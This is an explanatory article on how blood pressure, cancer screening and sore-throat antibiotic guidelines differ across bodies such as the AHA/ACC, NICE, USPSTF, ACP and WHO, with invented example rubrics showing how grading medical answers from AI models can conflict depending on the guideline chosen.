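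NICE treats a home or daytime average as equivalent to a clinic reading 5 mm Hg higher, so it pairs 135/85 with 140/90. These out-of-clinic readings can identify people whose pressure rises only in the clinic (the white-coat effect). But NICE's diagnostic process starts with a clinic reading of at least 140/90, so the patient at 134/84 would not normally get a monitor. If their pressure is higher at home than in the clinic (masked hypertension), their doctor could miss it.

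### Risk calculators do different jobs

Each guideline relies on a different calculator to estimate ten-year risk:

| Calculator | Who uses it | What it predicts | Cut-off for high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | AHA and ACC | Heart attack, stroke and heart failure | 7.5% |
| SCORE2 | ESC | Fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular disease | 10%, or 5% with other risk factors |
| QRISK3 | NICE | Heart attack and stroke | 10% |

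The percentages are not interchangeable. PREVENT includes heart failure, which adds to the total, and was built with American data from 1992 to 2022. The previous American calculator predicted about twice the risk observed in a recent sample of 3.3 million adults. The American panel chose 7.5% partly because it roughly matches a score of 15% on Framingham, an older calculator that SPRINT used to select participants.

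SCORE2 has separate versions for four European regions, so the same person can get a different result in another country. The ESC also lets doctors move people with a score between 5% and 10% into the high-risk group if they have another risk factor, such as South Asian ethnicity, pre-eclampsia in a past pregnancy or a family history of early heart disease.

The calculators also affect different decisions. Between 130/80 and 140/90, PREVENT determines when an American patient should start a drug. High-risk patients should start immediately, and low-risk patients should start only if lifestyle change fails. SCORE2 helps determine whether a European patient should take a drug at all. QRISK3 doesn't affect NICE's advice about blood pressure drugs in this range, because that advice starts at 140/90.

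The low-risk patient falls below every cut-off, so the choice of calculator does not explain why the guidelines disagree about their care. Suppose another 52-year-old at 134/84 scored 12% on all three calculators. The American guideline would recommend a drug immediately, the ESC would recommend one if three months of lifestyle change failed, and NICE would still not recommend one.

### The case for starting at 130/80

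Cardiovascular risk rises gradually with blood pressure, with no sudden jump at a systolic pressure of 140 mm Hg. Jones and colleagues cite an analysis of 344,716 people in 48 trials, in which each 5 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the rate of cardiovascular events by about 9% in people without cardiovascular disease. If the same proportion applies to low-risk people below 140/90, waiting until they reach that level to treat them means accepting some preventable heart attacks and strokes.

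Ten-year risk can also make treatment look less useful than it is. A 52-year-old may have a low risk over the next decade but a much higher one over the next 30 years. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, and people exposed to higher pressure for longer are more likely to develop cardiovascular disease. NICE warns that the ten-year figure may understate lifetime risk.

The most relevant trial for this patient is PREVER-Prevention. It enrolled adults aged 30 to 70 who were not at high risk and whose blood pressure was still between 120/80 and 139/89 after three months of lifestyle advice. Those who took a low-dose diuretic combination were less likely than those on a placebo to reach 140/90 or more. They also had less thickening of the heart muscle.

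Both results are surrogate outcomes, however, and the trial did not show that the drugs prevented heart attacks or strokes. The American recommendation reflects this in its stated purposes for treatment, which are to reduce cardiovascular events and deaths in high-risk people at 130/80, and to prevent organ damage and a further rise in blood pressure in low-risk people. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data on the net benefit for low-risk people are limited.

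The panel nevertheless gives its recommendation to start a drug its strongest class, Class 1, with a middle rating for the evidence. The target the drug is meant to reach in these patients, below 130/80, is only a Class 2b recommendation, meaning that it "may be reasonable".

### The case for waiting until 140/90

The main argument for waiting is that low-risk people have less to gain. The ESC estimates that one standard-dose drug lowers clinic blood pressure by about 9/5 mm Hg. At a 9% reduction in events for every 5 mm Hg, that would cut the event rate by about 16%:

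| Per 1,000 people over ten years | Low risk (4%) | High risk (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Events without a drug | 40 | 150 |
| Events with a drug | 34 | 127 |
| Events prevented | 6 | 23 |
| People treated to prevent one event | About 160 | About 43 |

The 4% and 15% are illustrative, and the low-risk result probably overstates the benefit. Drugs tend to lower blood pressure less when it starts lower, and the calculation assumes that the relative benefit also applies to people like this patient, which is disputed. The people without cardiovascular disease in the 48 trials started with an average diastolic pressure of 89, compared with the patient's 84. A 2018 meta-analysis cited in Patient.info's *Hypertension treatment* found that drugs reduced deaths and cardiovascular disease in primary prevention when systolic pressure started at 140 or more, but found no such benefit at lower levels.

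On these figures, 994 of the 1,000 low-risk people would take a drug for a decade and it would not prevent an event for them. Some would have side effects. In trials of high-risk people, aiming for a systolic pressure below 130 caused one extra case of low blood pressure for every 508 people and one extra electrolyte disturbance for every 3,222. Jones and colleagues describe the harms as infrequent and usually mild, but say that trials have examined them less carefully than the benefits. Even rare harms could outweigh a small benefit, especially for someone who dislikes taking tablets.

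A lower threshold also gives many more people a diagnosis. At 130/80, 46.7% of American adults have hypertension, according to Halsey (2025). Each new patient needs appointments and monitoring from the health service. NICE modelled the cost-effectiveness of drugs for people with readings of 140/90 to 159/99. At age 60, treatment was good value at a ten-year risk of 10%, but the result was uncertain at around 5%.

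This model did not cover readings below 140/90, so it does not show that treating the 52-year-old would be poor value. For people aged 40 and 50 with stage 1 hypertension, treatment was good value even at a 5% risk. The committee also set aside several studies of lower blood pressure because too many participants had kidney disease or previous cardiovascular events. NICE therefore set its higher threshold more because it lacked suitable evidence of benefit than because it had evidence that drugs do not work.

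The direct evidence favours waiting for this patient, since no trial described here shows that a drug would prevent a heart attack or stroke in someone like them. A doctor could still reasonably offer a drug to a patient who cares more about a small reduction in lifetime risk than about avoiding daily tablets. A trial in low-risk people could measure the benefit, but it would need many participants and a long follow-up because so few would have a heart attack or stroke.

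### Two rubrics for the same patient

Suppose the 52-year-old describes the six months of lifestyle change and asks a model whether to start medication. The two rubrics below and their point values are invented for illustration. One is based on the AHA and ACC guideline, and the other on NICE's.

| Points | AHA and ACC rubric | NICE rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7 | Recommends starting medication, since lifestyle change has not brought the reading below 130/80 | Explains that blood pressure medication is not recommended at this reading | Contradictory |
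| +3 | Identifies the reading as stage 1 hypertension | Explains that the reading is below the threshold for hypertension | Contradictory |
| +1 | Says that the reading is above normal | Says that the reading is raised | Different wording |
| +2 | Advises regular blood pressure monitoring | Advises another measurement within five years, preferably sooner | Different wording, compatible |
| +2 | Says that the decision should rest on several properly taken readings | Same | Agree |
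| +3 | Advises continuing with a healthy diet and exercise | Same | Agree |
| +2 | Advises urgent care for a reading of 180/120 or more with symptoms such as chest pain or new confusion | Same | Agree |

The contradictory criteria account for 10 of the 20 points in each rubric. The disagreement over the label is partly about definitions, and an answer could explain that American doctors call this blood pressure hypertension and British doctors do not. The disagreement over medication is harder to resolve, because the patient either starts a drug or doesn't.

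The American medication criterion restates an explicit recommendation, while the NICE criterion is inferred from the 140/90 threshold at which NICE's drug recommendations start. NICE has no recommendation against drugs at 134/84, so a criterion that rewarded an answer for calling the drug dangerous or useless would go further than NICE does.

The guidelines differ in detail on monitoring, but one answer can satisfy both. Advice to check again in a few months meets both criteria, while advice to come back in five years would probably fail the American one. A careless grader could also create a false conflict by marking "a little high" as wrong because the criterion says "above normal".

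A rubric criterion that fits both guidelines can conflict with one or both if its writer makes it more specific. Both bodies want reliable readings, but a criterion requiring ambulatory monitoring for a clinic reading of 134/84 would go beyond what NICE recommends. Both support urgent care for very high readings with signs of organ damage, but neither sends everyone above 180/120 to hospital. For patients without such signs, the American guideline recommends prompt outpatient treatment with tablets, and NICE recommends tests for organ damage and, if these find none, a review within seven days.

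The same is true of lifestyle advice. Both bodies encourage exercise, a healthy diet and less salt. But the American guideline also recommends managing stress, while NICE removed its advice on relaxation therapies in 2019 because the evidence was too weak. The American guideline recommends that all adults reduce or eliminate alcohol, whereas NICE encourages people who drink excessively to cut down. A criterion for "advises lifestyle change" would work in both countries, but one for "advises stress management and giving up alcohol" would follow only the American guideline.

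## At what age should cancer screening start?

A 46-year-old American woman at average risk of breast cancer can get three different answers about whether she needs a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) recommends one every two years from age 40. In *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (2026), the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, tells doctors to explain the benefits and harms and let the woman choose. The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging, which represent doctors who perform and read the scans, urge women to have one every year from 40 in *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward that May Cost Lives*.

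In England, the NHS would not invite her to breast screening for several years. It sends first invitations between the ages of 50 and 53, according to *Who breast screening is for*.

None of this advice applies to a woman who has found a lump or has other symptoms.

### Breast screening: who recommends what

Three other bodies fall between these positions. The American Cancer Society, a charity, recommends yearly mammograms from 45, according to AAFP's *ACS Releases Guideline on Breast Cancer Screening*. The European Commission's breast cancer initiative suggests screening from 45 but less often. In a draft that it never finalised, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care suggested not screening women in their forties systematically (*Breast Cancer (Update)*, 2024).

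| Body | Ages 40–49 | Interval | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2024 | Recommends screening | 2 years | Recommends to 74; insufficient evidence from 75 |
| American Cancer Society, 2015 | Optional at 40–44, recommended from 45 | 1 year to age 54, then 2 years or 1 | Continue while in good health with at least 10 years to live |
| American College of Radiology and Society of Breast Imaging | Recommend screening | 1 year | No upper age limit, unless serious illness limits life expectancy |
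| ACP, 2026 | The woman decides with her doctor | 2 years | Recommends to 74; discuss stopping from 75 |
| European Commission initiative | Suggests screening from 45 | 2–3 years at 45–49, 2 years at 50–69, 3 years at 70–74 | To 74 |
| Canadian draft, 2024 | Suggests no systematic screening, but offers it to informed women who want it | 2–3 years | Suggests screening to 74, not after |
| NHS | No routine invitation | 3 years | Invitations stop at 71; available on request after that |

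All seven support screening for women in their fifties and sixties, though they disagree about how often. The main conflicts are over women in their forties and women over 74.

The dispute about frequency persists partly because no randomised trial has compared yearly with two-yearly mammograms and reported deaths. The closest is a Finnish trial of 14,765 women in their forties, which compared yearly with three-yearly invitations and found similar numbers of deaths from breast cancer. The American College of Radiology points to computer models in which yearly screening prevents more deaths. The USPSTF's models also estimate that yearly screening from 40 to 74 would cause about 50% more false positives and 50% more overdiagnosis than screening every two years. A guideline body can therefore prefer yearly screening if it puts preventing deaths first, or two-yearly screening if it wants more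 benefit for each harm.

### What ten more years of screening add

The USPSTF commissioned six teams from the Cancer Intervention and Surveillance Modeling Network (CISNET) to simulate the lives of women screened on different schedules. The figures below compare starting at 50 with starting at 40 for women who have a mammogram every two years until 74.

| Over a lifetime, per 1,000 women screened | Start at 50 | Start at 40 | Added by starting at 40 |
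|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 6.7 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| False positives | About 860 | 1,376 | About 500 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | About 12 | 14 | 2 |

The USPSTF gives the totals for starting at 40 and the increases, and the approximate figures are calculated from these. The 1.3 is the median of the six models' differences, so it does not equal 8.2 minus 6.7.

A false positive is a suspicious result in a woman who turns out not to have cancer. False positives outnumber women because each woman has up to 18 mammograms. Most false positives lead to more scans, and some to a biopsy. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real one that would never have caused trouble, so treating it brings only harm. Nobody can tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, and the models' estimates of how many there are range from 4 to 37 per 1,000 women who start screening at 40.

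Breast cancer screening from 50 to 74 produces about 130 false positives for each death it averts. Starting at 40 averts more deaths, but produces nearly 400 more false positives for each additional death averted. Whether starting at 40 is worthwhile depends on how much a woman minds being called back for more tests, compared with how much she values a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer.

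The estimate of 1.3 probably overstates what a 46-year-old would gain by starting now. She has already missed the mammograms at 40, 42 and 44, so starting now rather than at 50 adds two mammograms instead of the five she would have added by starting at 40. It also adds fewer false positives. The benefit may be larger if she is Black, because Black women in the United States are about 40% more likely to die of breast cancer than white women. In four models built for Black women, starting at 40 averted 1.8 more deaths per 1,000 than starting at 50.

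The number of false positives also depends on the country. In England, 4 of every 100 women screened need further tests and one of those four has cancer, according to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*. That is about 3 false positives per 100 mammograms, while the American figures for women who start at 50 give nearly 7. The two sources may count slightly differently, but a guideline body that expects fewer false positives has less harm to weigh against the same benefit.

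### Why the American panel changed its mind

In 2016, the USPSTF recommended routine breast cancer screening from 50 and left women in their forties to decide individually. When it changed this advice in 2024, it cited the new modelling and a rise in breast cancer among women in their forties, which averaged 2% a year from 2015 to 2019. No new trial comparing screening with no screening prompted the change.

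Trial evidence is weaker for women in their forties than for older women. An earlier meta-analysis, which the USPSTF still relies on, combined the trials by age:

| Age | Trials | Reduction in breast cancer deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39–49 | 9 | 8% | 25% lower to 2% higher |
| 50–59 | 7 | 14% | 3% to 32% lower |
| 60–69 | 5 | 33% | 17% to 46% lower |
| 70–74 | 3 | 20% | 49% lower to 28% higher |

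For women aged 39 to 49, the mammography trials' results are consistent with either a useful benefit or none. The trials began enrolling women more than 30 years ago, and mammography and treatment have changed since. Better scans might make screening more effective today, while better treatment might leave fewer deaths for it to prevent. None of the trials showed a difference in deaths from all causes.

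A British trial of yearly mammograms from age 40 or 41 adds support for an early start. It found fewer deaths from breast cancer, according to AJMC's *Screening for Breast Cancer at Younger Ages Linked to Reduced Mortality*. The relative reduction shrank after ten years, but the number of deaths prevented held steady. The researchers concluded that lowering the starting age from 50 to 40 could reduce deaths. However, because the trial tested yearly screening, it does not directly support the USPSTF's recommendation to screen every two years.

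During public consultation, some people objected that the USPSTF was relying on models and playing down the harms. The panel replied that it uses models only when trials have shown that a service works, to estimate how much difference a schedule makes. This is a reasonable use of models, but the case for starting at 40 depends more on the models' assumptions than the case for screening at 60 does.

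### How Canada reached the opposite default

The Canadian panel had much of the same evidence. It updated its own review of the trials and summarised the review done for the USPSTF for comparisons between screening schedules. It also commissioned a computer model, OncoSim, fitted to Canadian women.

The two panels measured the benefit over different periods. The Canadian panel worked with patients and experts to decide in advance that the smallest reduction in deaths that mattered was 1 per 1,000 women over ten years. By that standard, it judged that screening women in their forties might make little or no difference to deaths from breast cancer. The estimated reduction in deaths from any cause was 0.13 per 1,000. The CISNET estimate of 1.3 per 1,000 is above the threshold, but it covers a whole lifetime. A ten-year period misses deaths that screening at 45 prevents at 60, but it matches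 the period that most of the trial data cover.

The two panels also rated their certainty differently. The USPSTF had moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit, which earns a grade B. The Canadian panel used GRADE and rated the certainty as very low, even for women aged 50 to 74, whom it suggested screening. A difference that large probably reflects the rating systems as well as the evidence.

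The Canadian panel also reviewed research on how women weigh the benefits and harms of screening. It concluded that a majority of women in their forties may not think the benefits outweigh the harms, and found the opposite for women aged 50 to 74. Because preferences varied, it suggested offering a mammogram every two to three years to any woman in her forties who knew the benefits and harms and wanted one.

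The two recommendations therefore differ less in practice than they appear to. A 46-year-old who wants a mammogram after hearing the numbers should get one under either. If she has no strong view, the default is to screen her under the American recommendation but not the Canadian one.

The draft met fierce opposition. In The Conversation's *Ignoring reason and evidence*, critics called the decision dangerous and pointed out that most provinces had already lowered their starting age to 40 or promised to. The federal government suspended the task force in March 2025 (rdnewsNOW, *Canada launches new preventive health advisory committee after disbanding task force*, 2026). In June 2026, it announced a replacement, the National Advisory Committee on Preventive Health Services (Public Health Agency of Canada, *New National Advisory Committee to support preventive health care in Canada*, 2026).

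According to the old task force's website, its 2011 and 2018 breast screening guidelines are no longer current. A rubric writer who cites "the Canadian guideline" would therefore be using either an outdated document or a draft from a body that no longer exists, while the patient's province may already offer her a mammogram.

### Conflict inside the United States

Even when the country is specified, a rubric could be based on any of several guidelines. On when to start mammograms, American physicians could defensibly cite the US Preventive Services Task Force, the American Cancer Society, the American College of Radiology or the American College of Physicians. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has another position. It recommends that doctors offer mammograms from age 40, decide with the patient, and start by 50 at the latest, with one or two years between scans.

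The American College of Physicians (ACP) published its breast cancer screening advice in April 2026. It drew on the systematic reviews behind the American, Canadian and European recommendations and kept its 2019 starting age of 50 for routine screening, according to NEJM Clinician's *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Recommendations*. The ACP's *New guidance from ACP* (2026) states that for women in their forties the harms of screening "may outweigh the uncertain benefits".

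The radiologists replied that the new advice could lead to thousands of deaths and asked the ACP to defer to breast cancer experts. They argued that extra scans resolve most false alarms, that the anxiety is brief, and that well-designed studies estimate overdiagnosis at 10% or less of breast cancers. The USPSTF cites trial estimates of 11% to 19%.

The American College of Radiology and Society of Breast Imaging make a weaker case when they estimate the lives at stake. They warn of up to 10,000 extra deaths a year if only women aged 50 to 74 have mammograms, every other year. But the ACP also supports screening for women in their forties who choose it, so its policy should lead to fewer extra deaths. The societies also cite research in which regularly screened women were 47% less likely to die of breast cancer within 20 years of diagnosis. But women who attend regularly may be healthier or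 get better care in other ways, and finding a cancer earlier lengthens the time from diagnosis even if it doesn't delay death. The randomised trials avoid both problems and found smaller effects at most ages.

A test based on only one of these bodies' guidelines can mark another body's advice as a mistake. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared answers from 35 models with 142 USPSTF recommendations, using another model to judge whether each answer matched. The mismatches came mainly from models that avoided a definite recommendation. Criticizing models for this is fair on many questions, but a model that told the 46-year-old to weigh the benefits and harms with her doctor would be following the ACP and could still fail to match the USPSTF.

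### An invitation age is not personal advice

The NHS does not invite women under 50 for mammograms, but a mammogram may still be right for a woman of 46. The invitation age determines whom a public programme contacts automatically, and it depends on budgets, scanners and staff as well as on how common the cancer is at each age. A personal recommendation depends on the patient's own risk and what she cares about.

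The NHS stops inviting women for breast screening at 71, but women above that age have a right to free screening every three years if they ask, according to *71 or over?*. The guidance also warns that they are more likely to get breast cancer than younger women. A model that told a 73-year-old she no longer needed mammograms because the invitations had stopped would misstate the policy.

The NHS does not describe a similar right for women under 50. According to its guide, invitations start at 50 because most breast cancers develop after that age. This is a reason to prioritise older women, but it doesn't show that screening at 46 has no benefit.

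The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, is waiting for the AgeX trial before it makes a recommendation on screening younger women, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament. The trial is testing the effect of one extra mammogram shortly before age 50. The University of Oxford, which runs the trial, says little is known about screening women slightly younger than the current range. The government expected results in 2026, but the university now plans to publish the first report on deaths in 2027–28 and the final one in 2032–33.

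A small change in a rubric's wording can blur the distinction between what a screening programme offers and what a patient needs. "Explains that the NHS does not routinely invite women under 50" describes the programme accurately, but "Says that she does not need a mammogram until she is 50" turns the same fact into medical advice that the NHS has not given. Conversely, a criterion that rewards "tells her that she is due for a mammogram" could mislead a British reader into waiting for an appointment that nobody has scheduled.

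### The 46-year-old's question in four rubrics

Suppose the woman asks, "I'm 46 and at average risk of breast cancer. Do I need a mammogram?" She doesn't say where she lives. The four rubrics below are invented, and the NHS one contains the mistake just described.

| Points | USPSTF rubric | Radiology rubric | ACP rubric | Mistaken NHS rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | Recommends a mammogram now | Recommends a mammogram now | Explains benefits and harms and leaves the decision to her | Says that she does not need a mammogram until she is 50 |
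| +3 | Gives an interval of two years | Gives an interval of one year | Gives an interval of two years | Says that the NHS invites women every three years from age 50–53 |
| +1 | Tells her to see a doctor promptly about a lump | Same | Same | Same |

Four answers, all of which include the advice about lumps, would then score as follows:

| Answer | USPSTF rubric | Radiology rubric | ACP rubric | Mistaken NHS rubric |
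|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have one now, then every two years | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Have one now, then every year | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weigh the benefits and harms; if you choose screening, have one every two years | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wait for your NHS invitation at 50–53, then go every three years; you don't need one before that | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Each answer gets full marks under one rubric and loses points under the others. Three of the rubrics could come from physicians in the same American city.

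The criteria about frequency directly contradict each other, because an answer cannot recommend both one year and two as the right interval. The USPSTF and the ACP conflict less directly. The USPSTF also tells clinicians to fit decisions to the individual patient, so an answer could report its recommendation, explain the harms and tell the woman that the choice is hers. Graders could differ on whether that counts as "recommends a mammogram now".

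The conflict with the NHS rubric disappears if its first criterion rewards stating the fact about invitations instead. An answer could then recommend a mammogram every two years, explain how the NHS programme works, and get full marks under both the USPSTF and NHS rubrics. It would still be incomplete for a woman in Leeds, who would probably have to pay for a private mammogram and should know that the benefit at her age is uncertain.

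Guidelines can also differ on who is at "average risk". The USPSTF applies its advice to women whose mother or sister had breast cancer, but not to those with a harmful BRCA gene variant. The Canadian draft counts one such relative diagnosed after 50 as a moderately increased risk, and excludes women with a more extensive family history. A model that asks about family history before answering may therefore serve the patient better than one that simply accepts her description of her risk, but none of the four rubrics would reward it for asking.

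### Bowel and prostate screening

Guideline bodies also disagree about when to start screening for bowel cancer and which test to use. The usual choice is between a stool test, which looks for hidden blood, and colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove growths that might become cancer.

| Body | Ages | Test and interval |
|---|---|---|
| USPSTF, 2021 | 45–75, then selectively to 85 | Several options, including a stool test every year or a colonoscopy every ten years |
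| NHS in England | 50–74, then on request | Home stool test every two years |
| Council of the EU, 2022 | 50–74 | Stool test, followed by colonoscopy if positive |
| Japan's public programme | From 40 | Stool test every year, followed by colonoscopy if positive |

At 46, our patient would be old enough for bowel screening in the United States and Japan but too young for the English programme. At 50 she would qualify in all four places, and the guidelines would differ only on which test to use and how often to repeat it. Starting with a stool test is practical for a public programme because only people with a positive result then need a colonoscopy.

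The usual screening test for prostate cancer measures a protein called PSA in the blood. In 2018, the USPSTF gave it a grade C for men aged 55 to 69, which leaves the decision to each man and his doctor, and a D from 70. The test can find cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating them can leave men incontinent or impotent. The UK National Screening Committee has not supported inviting all men. In a November 2025 draft, it proposed screening only men with certain BRCA gene variants, every two years from 45 to 61. A British man of 50 or over without symptoms can still ask his GP for a PSA test after discussing the drawbacks, just as women can still have breast screening after 71 without an invitation.

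### A 50-year-old asks which screenings to have

Criteria can also contradict each other because of a disagreement about what the question covers. In one HealthBench conversation, case 08_05 in the Japanese adaptation, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two of the original criteria, worth seven points each, rewarded a reply for adding general lifestyle advice and checks for other conditions, including mammography, blood pressure, skin cancer, diabetes, hearing, vision and prostate cancer. Four other criteria penalised replies that strayed from the question, so a model could gain and lose points for the same list.

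Hisada and colleagues describe how a physician reviewing the case for Japan rewrote both seven-point criteria. The first now rewards explaining that symptoms such as blood in the stool, unexplained weight loss or a lasting change in bowel habit call for a medical visit instead of screening. The second rewards explaining that people should repeat the stool test every year after a negative result and have a colonoscopy, not another stool test, after a positive one.

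The rewriting removed the conflict over scope but tied part of the rubric to one country. The advice about symptoms applies in any country, and English doctors would also follow a positive stool test with a colonoscopy, but the English programme repeats the test every two years. The grader's instructions require an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion, so a reply that gave the English interval would fail the second criterion even if its advice on colonoscopy was correct.

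## When should an antibiotic be given, and for how long?

Antibiotic guidelines differ from those on blood pressure and cancer screening in that the right drug depends partly on the local bacteria, and treating one patient affects other people. An antibiotic that works in Chicago may fail in Leeds if the bacteria there have become resistant to it, whereas a blood pressure tablet that works in one city should also work in the other.

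Suppose doctors can treat a bladder infection with drug A or drug B (the figures here are invented). Drug A cures 95% of infections when the bacteria are susceptible to it and 45% when they are resistant, because some people recover without effective treatment. Drug B cures 88% everywhere.

| Infections resistant to drug A | Cured by drug A | Cured by drug B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.5% | 88% | A |
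| 14% | 88% | 88% | Equal |
| 40% | 75% | 88% | B |

Drug A is therefore the right recommendation in some places and drug B in others.

The effect on other people is harder to weigh. Each course of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria, which can spread. According to WHO, drug resistance contributes to millions of deaths a year, and overuse is one of its causes. A guideline body may therefore advise against a drug that would help the patient a little. But treatment can also protect others. The CDC, the US public health agency, says a person with strep throat is less able to pass it on after about 12 hours on a suitable antibiotic. A rubric usually grades advice to one person, so these effects count only if its writer adds a criterion for them.

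### Sore throat: score, test or treat

Viruses cause most sore throats. The most common bacterial cause is group A streptococcus ("strep"), and even that usually clears up without treatment. In 14 trials reviewed for a WHO guideline (2024), 82% of people who got a placebo or no treatment had no symptoms after a week.

The main reason to treat strep in much of the world is to prevent rheumatic fever, an immune reaction that usually starts 10 to 21 days after the infection. It can scar the heart valves, a condition called rheumatic heart disease. About 55 million people had it in 2021, and 360,000 died of it.

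NICE tells clinicians to use one of two symptom scores. Centor gives a point each for fever, no cough, tender glands at the front of the neck and pus on the tonsils. FeverPAIN gives a point each for recent fever, pus, seeking care within three days, severely inflamed tonsils, and no cough or cold.

| Score | NICE's advice |
|---|---|
| FeverPAIN 0–1, or Centor 0–2 | Do not offer an antibiotic |
| FeverPAIN 2–3 | Consider no antibiotic, or a back-up prescription |
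| FeverPAIN 4–5, or Centor 3–4 | Consider an immediate prescription or a back-up one |

Patients use a back-up prescription only if they don't start to improve within three to five days or if they get rapidly worse. NICE is cautious about antibiotics even at the highest scores because they shorten symptoms by only about 16 hours on average and complications are unlikely without them. It has separate advice for people who are very unwell or at high risk of complications.

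American doctors rely more on testing. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) recommends a throat test unless the symptoms clearly suggest a virus, and antibiotics only if the test finds strep. In 2025 it added a conditional recommendation, with very low certainty, to use a symptom score to decide whom to test. Clinicians should still consider testing people at high risk (ContagionLive, 2026). The update did not change treatment, according to UConn School of Pharmacy's *Optimizing Care in Streptococcal Pharyngitis*. A doctor in Leeds may therefore use a score to decide whether to prescribe, while a doctor in Chicago uses the same score to decide whether to test.

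For patients with a Centor score of 3 or 4, WHO's AWaRe (Access, Watch, Reserve) antibiotic book (2022) bases the decision on the local risk of rheumatic fever. It accepts withholding antibiotics where the risk is low and recommends them where it is high. At lower scores, it advises treating only the symptoms.

Consider a 10-year-old who has had a sore throat for two days, with fever, pus on the tonsils, tender glands and no cough, but is otherwise well. That is a Centor score of 4. Rubric writers who followed each source might produce these criteria:

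| Reference guideline | Criterion |
|---|---|
| NICE | Says that an immediate or back-up antibiotic prescription is an option |
| IDSA | Recommends a strep test, and antibiotics only if it is positive |
| AWaRe book, low risk of rheumatic fever | Says that antibiotics can be withheld |
| AWaRe book, high risk of rheumatic fever | Recommends antibiotics |

The last two criteria contradict each other, although they come from the same page of one book. Both become true if the rubric writer specifies the child's risk of rheumatic fever in each.

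NICE and the IDSA differ more in method. Rheumatic fever is rare in both countries. *Streptococcal Pharyngitis* (2024) estimates 0.5 cases per 100,000 people a year in the continental United States. WHO puts the chance of strep at 50% even with a Centor score of 4, so testing children with that score could spare about half of them a course of antibiotics. A back-up prescription also avoids some unnecessary courses, without the cost of a test. An answer that explained both approaches would be accurate, but it would fail the American criterion if it allowed antibiotics without a positive test.

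Advice can also change within one country. NICE withdrew its sore throat prescribing advice for children when NHS England issued interim guidance on strep in December 2022, during a surge in infections. NICE reinstated the advice in February 2023. A rubric criterion that was correct for a child in England in November 2022 could therefore have been wrong in December and correct again by spring.

### Where rheumatic fever is common

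Withholding antibiotics from a child at high risk of rheumatic fever could be a serious mistake. WHO estimated in its 2024 guideline that treating confirmed strep roughly halves the odds of rheumatic fever, though the margin of error runs from a 4% to a 72% reduction. If rheumatic fever followed 30 of every 10,000 untreated strep throats (an invented rate), halving the risk would prevent 15 cases for every 10,000 children treated. If it followed 3 of every million (also invented), doctors would have to treat more than 600,000 children to prevent one case, and many of those children would get diarrhoea or a rash.

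WHO strongly recommends antibiotics for anyone with a positive strep test. Where the risk of rheumatic fever is moderate or high and no test is available, it also strongly recommends them for children and adolescents with suspected strep. The evidence for the second recommendation is of very low certainty, but the panel judged that missing an infection could do lasting damage.

RHDAustralia's *Australian guideline for the prevention, diagnosis and management of acute rheumatic fever* (2025) recommends antibiotics for every high-risk young person with a sore throat, without waiting for a test. The group's 2026 update lists no change to this advice. WHO's panel rejected the same policy, even for high-risk populations. It accepted that treating everyone reduces rheumatic fever, but thought side effects, cost, resistance and the burden on health services outweighed the benefit.

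The guidelines conflict even when the place and the risk are stated. Suppose a high-risk child in a remote Australian community has a sore throat with a cough, a runny nose and no fever. A rubric based on the Australian guideline would reward recommending antibiotics, while one based on WHO's advice would reward withholding them. The Australian guideline acknowledges that only 20–40% of tonsillitis episodes are due to strep, so many children will take a drug they don't need. It gives more weight to the infections a doctor would otherwise miss. WHO itself directs readers to good national guidance, so the Australian guideline is the better reference for this child.

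The two guidelines also differ on skin sores (impetigo). WHO makes no recommendation for or against treating them specifically to prevent rheumatic fever, though it supports treating them for other reasons. Australia treats them partly to prevent rheumatic fever, because strep is associated with most cases there and nearly half of First Nations children in remote areas have impetigo at any one time.

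Knowing a patient's country is often not enough to establish their risk of rheumatic heart disease. In Australia, almost 80% of new cases in 2022 were in Indigenous people, and RHDAustralia explains that doctors there manage high-risk and low-risk people differently. A rubric criterion labelled "Australia" could therefore be wrong for most Australian children or for those at highest risk.

Guidelines also define "high risk" differently. WHO counts a population as low risk if fewer than 2 in every 100,000 children aged 5 to 14 get rheumatic fever each year, and treats everyone who is not clearly low risk as moderate or high risk. Australia defines high risk as more than 30 per 100,000. A population with 10 cases per 100,000 would be at moderate or high risk under WHO's definition but below Australia's threshold for high risk.

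WHO's own documents also partly conflict. The AWaRe book allows doctors in low-risk countries to withhold antibiotics even when strep is likely, while the 2024 guideline recommends treating anyone who tests positive, wherever they live. A doctor can follow both by testing only when a positive result would lead to treatment, as the book advises for adults. But if a low-risk patient has already tested positive, a rubric writer could cite WHO for either giving or withholding antibiotics. The book also uses the Centor score, while the 2024 panel declined to recommend any score because none had proved accurate across several populations.

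### Five days of penicillin or ten

The length of treatment depends on its purpose. *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections*, a systematic review, cites an analysis comparing 5 to 7 days of penicillin with 10 days. The longer course cleared the bacteria in one more patient for every 13 treated. The difference matters if the aim is to prevent rheumatic fever, but much less if it is only to relieve symptoms.

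Most guidelines still recommend a ten-day course. German, English and French guidelines accept shorter courses because rheumatic fever is rare in those countries, according to *Acute pharyngitis in children and adults*. NICE allows five to ten days and says five may be enough to cure the symptoms. The AWaRe book recommends five days where the risk of rheumatic fever is low and ten where it is high.

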